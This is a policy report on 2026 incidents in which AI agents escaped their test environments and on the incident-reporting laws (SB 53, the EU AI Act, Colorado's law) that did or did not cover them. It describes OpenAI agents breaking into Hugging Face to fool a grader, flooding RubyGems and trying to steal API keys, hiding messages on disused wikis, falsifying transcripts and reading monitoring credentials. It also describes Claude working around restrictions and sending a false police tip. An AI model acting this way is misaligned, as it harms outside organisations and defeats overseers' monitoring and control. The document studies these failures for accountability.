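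They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed two days later. But the leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been communicating through the service, or did not understand what that meant. By July 8 the agents had built another message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also highlights this passage.

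As at General Motors, different people at OpenAI knew different parts of the problem, though it took eight weeks rather than years for someone to put them together. The behaviour had arguably come to light by June 27, when security staff who had presumably not built the model learned of it. They could have stopped the test, but did not know enough about the problem to see why they should.

Routine monitoring might have revealed the rest. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company closely watched agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. These models also had the fewest safeguards. The employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

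### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR published their findings on August 26 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

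They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected the usual account, which was that the agents were after the answers to the test, as Hugging Face's evidence had suggested. The agents could already generate the answers, but expected the grader to reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

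Hugging Face could see from its own records what the agents did on its servers, but not why they did it. The reasons were in transcripts held by OpenAI, which include the text that a model writes while working through a problem.

#### What OpenAI put out of scope

The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on a list of seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to add. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions the models had received, what they did and why, how they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour.

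OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as July 7 to 13. The difference matters little because nearly all the transcripts METR read date from July 7 or later.

Under these limits, METR could not examine the first messages in May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI ran its investigation. As a result, no outsider examined why OpenAI let the test continue in June, which may be the most important question for Hugging Face.

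#### What the reviewers could not see

The reviewers had no access to the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut the model down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. Many transcripts had gaps, and some of the agents' communication took place on other services. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

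On their first two visits, the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller set. If OpenAI had not invited the reviewers back, they would have published a less accurate account, perhaps without knowing it.

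Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught several errors and expects it missed others. It also noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out.

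OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in cases marked in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but admits that the risk of deterring other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

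Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which had a great deal at stake, chose its investigators and decided what they saw. That is true, and General Motors did much the same when it hired Anton Valukas. But Valukas's inquiry covered General Motors' own failure to act, and it drew on far more witnesses than the nine OpenAI researchers METR spoke to in some depth. OpenAI did supply the broader data when the reviewers pointed out what was missing, and METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent.

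Hugging Face published its technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included lines of code and records from its systems, according to Forlini. OpenAI's report was almost entirely prose and omitted the instructions it had given the agents. METR supplied some of the missing detail, explaining that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw in each task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

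### Junk packages at RubyGems

RubyGems distributes code packages for the programming language Ruby. On May 11, the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages there, according to its *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. RubyGems stopped accepting new users the next day and reopened registration on May 16. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the service, who called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

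The RubyGems maintainers could see the packages but could not tell who had written them, even from their contents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the packages were collecting meeting calendars and agendas from British councils, including Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. The councils publish these documents on their websites, and the security companies that studied the attack in May could not work out its purpose.

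### The disused wikis

The explanation came from another incident. In early September, four researchers reported that AI agents had been communicating through disused public wikis. In May, agents with limited time to look up information on the web had used one of these, a German site called DseWiki, to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

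A disused wiki is unlikely to prompt complaints, because it has few visitors and its owner may no longer check it. The messages were on public pages, however, so outsiders could examine the evidence without a right of access or the company's cooperation, as they could with Grok's images. If the agents had chosen a private service, the researchers would not have been able to read the messages.

On September 11, three of the four researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published a second report attributing the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. This proves little on its own, because anyone could have used that label. The researchers accept that their evidence is circumstantial.

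The researchers' best evidence was the overlap with the wikis. Agents that returned to RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the agents on the wikis had. The May packages sought different files, but of a similar kind and by the same methods. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds the overlap the most convincing point, because OpenAI had already accepted responsibility for the wikis. Without that admission, the researchers could have shown that the same agents were probably behind both incidents, but not whose agents they were.

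#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been involved. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026), the company said the agents had used the service "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It promised to keep investigating as part of a wider review of what its agents do during training and testing.

That describes the council documents well enough, but the researchers also reported that on May 12 the agents tried to steal users' API keys, the codes that let software act on a person's account. The quoted statement neither confirms nor denies the attempt, and it leaves open whether the agents obtained any keys.

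RubyGems cannot settle the question either. Its *Security advisory* (2026), published on July 22, announced a flaw that could have exposed such keys. Willison identifies it as the flaw the agents had tried to use. RubyGems had found no sign of misuse in its access logs, but the logs cover only a recent period. The attempt was four months old by the time the researchers named OpenAI, so the relevant records may no longer have existed.

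The size of the attack is uncertain too. The researchers attribute more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12 to OpenAI's agents, but Mend counted tens of thousands from thousands of accounts. Either the researchers could identify only some of the agents' packages, or somebody else was flooding the service at the same time. OpenAI could presumably tell which from its logs.

The researchers understood from conversations with people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible for the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face investigation, or it knew and decided to keep quiet. If OpenAI had not found the attack, a duty to report would not have helped RubyGems.

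### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's cases became public because the company reported them. At the end of July, a little over a week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gone beyond its tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations. It disclosed a fourth case in early September, according to Muncaster. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin.

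The timing suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted other developers to search their records, or at least made them more willing to publish what they found. If so, one victim's announcement helped reveal AI behaviour at companies that had nothing to do with the original attack. A confidential complaint to a regulator would have been less likely to do this.

Anthropic had found an earlier escape more or less by chance. In April it disclosed that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained access it was not supposed to have. Booth reports that the company realised this when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

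In October Anthropic described a larger group of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

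#### The tip to the Philadelphia police

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The spam label probably prevented any harm, but it also made the police less likely to notice anything odd. Police forces receive many useless tips, and officers who discard one have no reason to ask whether an AI model wrote it. Unlike in the break-ins, the victim had all the evidence, a single message, from the first day, but nothing in the message connected it with Anthropic.

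A false tip that reached the police and named a real person as a suspect would be far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen found out that ChatGPT had falsely called him a murderer because he saw the output himself. Someone named in a false tip might not find out until a detective called, and would probably suspect a neighbour or an enemy before an AI company.

### Why the victims could not name the cause

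Unlike Uber's drivers and ChatGPT's users, the organisations whose systems AI agents entered or misused in 2026 often didn't know whose AI they were dealing with, even when they had good evidence of the damage. Hugging Face had records of roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. The company could tell from these records that AI agents were responsible, but it could not name the agents' developer in its July 16 announcement.

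The agents were hard to trace to OpenAI partly because they worked through other people's property. On the way to Hugging Face, they used Hugging Face users' accounts, a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and the outside account where they stored their files. An investigator following those traces would have reached several more victims before reaching OpenAI.

The motive was also misleading. Investigators usually ask who would gain from a crime, but a Southwark council agenda has no obvious value to criminals. The RubyGems attack made sense only to someone who knew that an AI agent might use a public service to complete a research task.

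These obstacles make individual rights of little help. The right of access that the drivers used belongs to people, not companies, and the person must know which organisation to ask. US courts let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and then seek orders that require service providers to identify an account's owner. Here, though, such an order might have identified a Hugging Face user whose login the agents had taken. For RubyGems, attribution took four months and required an outside team that happened to have studied the wikis.

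The developer is in a far better position because it has the agents' transcripts. But transcripts can be unreliable too. The agents at OpenAI worked hard to alter the record of their actions, again to fool the grader. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All looked like small trials that were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. According to Sabin, the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Records would be safer in a system the agents cannot reach.

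Records also don't help if nobody searches them. RubyGems announced on May 12 that it had been attacked, and from then on OpenAI could in principle have searched its agents' activity for the service's name. It evidently either did not look, did not find anything or did not tell RubyGems. Hugging Face was luckier, because its announcement came three days before OpenAI had its own reason to investigate. Developers could rely less on luck to find such matches if they routinely checked newly announced attacks against their agents' logs.

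Another remedy would be to have agents identify their developer whenever they act on an outside system. The letters "oai" in the package names identified the developer by accident. With such a label, the Philadelphia police would have known whom to call. Labels would work best for agents that make mistakes openly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. They would be less reliable for agents that try to hide their actions, and people could forge them to blame a competitor.

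### Lawsuits over the incidents

It is unclear whether any of the victims has sued. Others filed the best-known suits that cite such incidents: California's attorney general, the states that sued OpenAI in October, and a group of non-profits that includes Public Citizen. None of these suits had produced a judgment on the incidents by early December 2026.

Hugging Face could show a loss more easily than the non-profits, because it had to investigate the break-in, replace credentials and secure its systems. OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible, so who broke in would not be in dispute. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had been careless. The June 27 alert would be central to that question, and Hugging Face could use discovery to obtain the records about it that METR's review left out.

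The affected parties also have good reasons not to sue. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and the two companies have cooperated on the investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive chose to press publicly for openness, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A few days without new registrations may have cost RubyGems less than a lawyer would, and the owner of a disused wiki has probably lost almost nothing. Shavell's point about small harms applies here. A suit over the RubyGems attack could reveal a lot about how OpenAI supervises its agents, but most of the benefit would go to people other than RubyGems.

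### The five questions

1. **Who noticed first?** An OpenAI team saw agents breaking their restrictions in late May, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. Mend and the maintainers noticed the flood at RubyGems, and outside researchers exposed the use of the wikis. Anthropic reported its own four break-ins and the Philadelphia tip, which the police had received without knowing what it was.
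2. **How long did it take?** Hugging Face cut the agents off within two days of their entering its main systems, and OpenAI recognised them as its own a week later. The first package from OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems on May 5, six days before Mend raised the alarm and four months before anyone named OpenAI. The use of the wikis also took about four months to come out, and the false tip about two. Anthropic made its first three break-ins public at the end of July, but it is less clear how long it had known of them.
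3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** OpenAI and Hugging Face did so together by comparing credentials. Researchers linked the wikis and RubyGems to OpenAI, which then confirmed both. For the Philadelphia tip and the four break-ins, the attribution came from Anthropic.
4. **What became public?** The Hugging Face case produced three detailed reports, from the victim, the developer and the outside reviewers, though none of the outsiders examined OpenAI's decision to let the test run on. On RubyGems, OpenAI gave a short statement that left the attempted theft of keys unexplained. The messages on the wikis had been public all along. Anthropic published its own account of Claude's actions on real websites, including the tip.
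5. **What changed?** OpenAI shut down the experimental model, stopped using ExploitGym, and promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring of agents in training and testing. It is still reviewing their earlier activity, including the RubyGems attack. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, before it knew who had tried to exploit it. Anthropic's internal evaluations lost their live internet access, which should prevent another false tip from a test but not from a customer's agent.

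## Laws that require developers to report incidents

RubyGems waited four months to learn whose agents had attacked it, and then found out from researchers who had started out investigating something else. A duty to report incidents should make such discoveries depend less on luck. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, both in force when the agents escaped in 2026, require developers to report certain events to a public authority even if nobody complains, but they define those events very differently. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, while California took the view that its law did not require a report.

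### What each law counts as an incident

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report any of these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.
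- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Unless somebody is physically hurt or the damage is enormous, a developer has to report only very dangerous deception.

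The AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as an event that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". Article 55 requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines and includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report.

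| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
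| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour rule a suitable authority such as the police | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Nothing automatically |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

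The Code allows developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The difference matters most when there is a single victim. If a chatbot contributed to a suicide in Europe, its developer might have to report the death, because the Act covers deaths that a system indirectly led to. In California, the developer would have to report it only if an ordinary conversation with a released product counted as a "loss of control", which seems unlikely. The 24-hour rule would not have helped before the Tumbler Ridge shooting either, because it applies only when a critical safety incident puts lives at risk, and a user planning violence in a chat is not such an incident.

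Read literally, the European definition of a serious incident is broad. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons could be a serious incident. So could a batch of false late marks. The AI Office is unlikely to want a report on every invented biography, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be.

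Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim. If OpenAI had filed a report on RubyGems with both authorities in May, the RubyGems maintainers might still have learned nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The annual summary will not name companies. Another developer whose agents run in a similar sandbox would not learn from it which weakness to look for.

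### A lower threshold that California and New York gave up

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own without a user's request, or if their technical controls failed critically. The requirement covered events that increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks the governor should have signed that version.

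New York's legislature passed almost the same definition in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments kept New York's shorter deadline, so from January 2027 developers will have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares both laws with one in Illinois that also provides for incident reporting.

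The original New York wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company and OpenAI's controls had clearly failed. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not raise the risk of a far larger harm, but that would be hard to defend when the agents had just broken into two companies' systems.

### The 2026 incidents under both definitions

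According to Pho, California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This is clearly right for most of the definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The wording on deception is more open to dispute. The agents at OpenAI falsified records of their own actions, built a hidden message board and rebuilt it after it disappeared. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had not designed the test to elicit deception, so the exception for such tests may not apply. But METR found that the agents were trying to fool the test's grader, which is not clearly part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The state would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Regulators could reasonably disagree about that, and a company that decides for itself whether to report will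 naturally choose the interpretation that doesn't require it to.

The attack on RubyGems, the messages on the disused wiki and Claude's false murder tip are further below California's line.

Europe's definition is less clear. The Code's reference to cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack well, and OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI did not file one on the wiki either. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious" rather narrowly.

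That would be defensible for the wiki incident, which *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) also places below the Act's threshold. It is harder to justify for RubyGems, which had to stop accepting new users for several days and where the agents may have been trying to get credentials. In Euractiv, OpenAI said only that it had not been able to confirm that attempt. A company that cannot establish what its agents did can always say that it has not yet discovered a reportable incident.

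SB 53 has the same weakness. Its 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", not when it first notices something odd. General Motors delayed its own reporting deadline in much the same way.

### Does the AI Act apply to a model still in testing?

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model.

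*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by the legal commentator Zhang Ying on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reads the EU AI Act narrowly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the Act's duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, depend on a model's release. A model that stays in the laboratory would have no provider, so nobody would have to file a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, therefore suggests that OpenAI's report on Hugging Face may have gone beyond what the Act required.

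*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the broad reading and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Several passages in the Act support this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The preamble exempts purely internal use, but only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so if the developer later releases the model, the testing before release counts as part of the regulated model's life.

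For a model that never leaves the laboratory, the text of the Act supports the narrow reading, but its purpose supports the broad one, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model behind it was for sale. The exclusion for research also makes most sense if the research stays inside the research environment, and these agents did not stay there.

The Hugging Face case may not settle whether purely experimental models count, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a family of models that OpenAI was releasing at about the same time. The AI Office could therefore address the incident without deciding that question. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If every agent in a future attack runs on an unreleased model, the developer will have a better argument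 that it doesn't have to report the incident.

California's SB 53 avoids this problem because it applies to anyone who has trained a sufficiently large model or begun to train one, and its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The law therefore clearly covers models in testing, but it requires more harm than the 2026 incidents caused. The EU's threshold for harm is lower, but its rules may not cover testing, where most of those incidents began.

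### What officials did next

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses publicly that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August 2 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| August 29 | The Commission confirms that the AI Office has sent information requests to developers |
| September 11 | Researchers link RubyGems to OpenAI |
| September 30 | California's attorney general announces a subpoena to OpenAI |
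| October 14 | Euronews reports that the AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies |

The August requests, the first known use of the Commission's new powers, went to more than 30 companies, according to Huxiu, and concerned systemic risks. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic and on doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the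 requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. It is unclear whether she meant the August requests or new ones.

The investigations Bloomberg described on December 4 could start that month. Reuters, which relayed the story, said the Commission had not yet opened them.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was already formally investigating the Hugging Face attack when his office served its subpoena, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the investigation as one of several inquiries and mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was stepping up its own probe of OpenAI and other developers.

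In response to the subpoenas, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that neither reporting law had made public. The complaint that the office filed in November also refers to agents that got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

The state alleges that, apart from the total, OpenAI gave it only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the accusation that the company held back details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, even a subpoena produced little beyond the total, and the state has to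 go to court for the rest.

#### Reports or outside revelations?

OpenAI's report to the AI Office may have contributed to the European requests, but its effect is hard to isolate because three detailed accounts of the attack were public by the end of August.

Outsiders clearly disclosed the RubyGems attack first. The AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with OpenAI by September 18, a week after the researchers had published their findings. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, when OpenAI had not reported the wiki.

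California maintains that OpenAI had no incident to report under SB 53. If so, the reporting duty did not contribute to the state's investigation. The attorney general used public disclosures to decide what to investigate, and general powers to demand documents.

On this evidence, public disclosure prompted most of the official action, and the power to ask questions produced most of the new information. Companies may report more readily in future, because the reporting duties were new and the Commission could not enforce its own reporting rules until three weeks after the attack. OpenAI's Hugging Face report also shows that a developer will sometimes report when the law is unclear, although that incident was already public or about to become so.

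### Who else can report to California

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to give members of the public, as well as developers, a way to report a critical safety incident. The form has fields for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies.

An outsider often cannot give those reasons. On July 16, Hugging Face could have described the attack better than anyone, but it did not know whose agents were responsible or whether the model was large enough for SB 53 to apply. It also could not have known whether the agents had deceived their developer. The office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, and a person who reports has no right to an answer. The channel is therefore a weak version of the fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described, because people can report an incident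 but get no remedy.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

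Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, give employees who use it monthly updates on what the company has done in response, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

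*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. The people who first see something strange may not qualify. If the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May worked on, for instance, training infrastructure, risk assessment was presumably not its job. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. However, a company can keep quiet about an incident below the threshold without violating the reporting rule, so an employee who reported such an incident would need some other ground for protection.

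The public does not know whether anyone has used either channel, because reports from developers and employees are exempt from California's public records law and the first official summaries will not appear before January 2027. Some employees have gone public instead. The state's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff warning of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. Another OpenAI employee spoke anonymously to the press about gaps in monitoring. SB 53's protections do not cover disclosures to journalists.

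### OpenAI's own reporting framework

On September 16, 2026, five days after the researchers linked OpenAI to RubyGems, the company announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment more quickly and disclosed further cases. Misalignment here means that a model does something its developer did not expect or intend.

Under SB 53 and the AI Act, whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on whether it involved an injury, a breach or a disruption, and how serious that was. OpenAI's framework starts with the model's conduct instead. Under that framework, an agent that leaves messages on a disused wiki has misbehaved even if the owner never notices, and so has an agent that sends police a false tip. The rent agent's false log entry would also be misalignment, although no California incident law would require anyone to report it.

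This is a better way to find dangerous behaviour early, because the harm a fault causes depends partly on chance. The tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, did no damage only because it looked like spam.

The framework is a less reliable source of information for outsiders than a law. OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment and can change that definition. Regulators can fine it for an omission only if its statements about its reporting are misleading. In a complaint filed two months later, the attorney general accused the company of still withholding the full set of incidents. Even so, the announcement made more cases public in one day than the two reporting laws had by then.

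### How low should the threshold be?

A low reporting threshold would let regulators learn of near misses, such as the alert at OpenAI on June 27. If that alert had been reportable under the Code's five-day deadline, the AI Office would have known about it by July 2, nine days before the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report could have arrived as late as July 12, during the attack.

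One objection to these laws is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle, as the US car safety regulator did before the ignition switch recall. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by 13 writers, one of whom has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, includes how to sort incident information among the choices California has yet to make. It also calls for the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, which currently looks like the more urgent problem.

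The number of reports depends on which incidents developers must report. Suppose five developers each lost control of agents in testing 80 times a year, an invented rate based on OpenAI's total. They would file 400 reports a year, or about eight a week, and a small team could read them all properly. If developers had to report every false statement by a chatbot, ChatGPT alone, with 700 million weekly users, could generate more reports in a day than an office could read in a year.

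The risk of too many reports is a good reason not to require individual reports of everyday errors, but a poor reason to exempt incidents in which an agent breaks out of a test and enters someone else's system. Such incidents are easy to define and rare enough to handle, and developers have less room to argue about whether they are serious. For common faults, periodic counts would be more useful, much as carmakers report complaints quarterly and deaths individually.

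A harder objection to answer is that a low threshold may discourage developers from looking for incidents. Under both laws, the deadline depends on when the developer learns about an incident, and SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to discover one. A company that searches its agents' logs thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result. Lowering the threshold would therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor agents during testing.

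On November 18, California recommended expanding incident reporting, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had itself asked for a stronger SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### The five questions

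1. **Who noticed first?** Developers and victims noticed the incidents before any regulator did. The AI Office received a report from OpenAI on Hugging Face, but researchers exposed RubyGems and the wiki.
2. **How long did it take?** The Commission confirmed its information requests less than six weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had reached RubyGems in May, and the company had still filed no formal report with the AI Office in mid-September. The total of more than 80 losses of control became public in November.
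3. **Who attributed the behaviour?** The reporting duties left this to the developer, which has to recognise its own agents before it can report them. For RubyGems, outsiders did it first.
4. **What became public?** Neither law led to the publication of an incident report. The public learned what it knows from the companies' own statements, the victims, the researchers and California's lawsuit.
5. **What changed?** OpenAI introduced its misalignment framework, and California recommended wider reporting. In early December 2026, SB 53's threshold was still the one that the Hugging Face attack had failed to meet.

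## Laws and proposals that combine or exchange the two designs

California and the EU make developers report incidents to officials, but neither gives victims a right to hear about them. In 2026 Colorado dropped most of the duties in its AI law and kept the rights for affected people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, links the two designs by making a company easier to sue if it neglects certain duties.

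### Colorado keeps the rights and drops most duties

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, and supporters called it the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It addressed discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or something similar. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, and it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

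The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's summary of its old act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with the text of its new one, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A deployer is a company that uses the software to make decisions.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |
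| Checks by deployers | Risk programme, impact assessment and annual review | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Developer's documentation | For deployers, with a public summary | For deployers only, including known risks and important updates |
| Notice to the person | Yes | Yes, with more detail within 30 days of an adverse decision |
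| Correction of data | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision |
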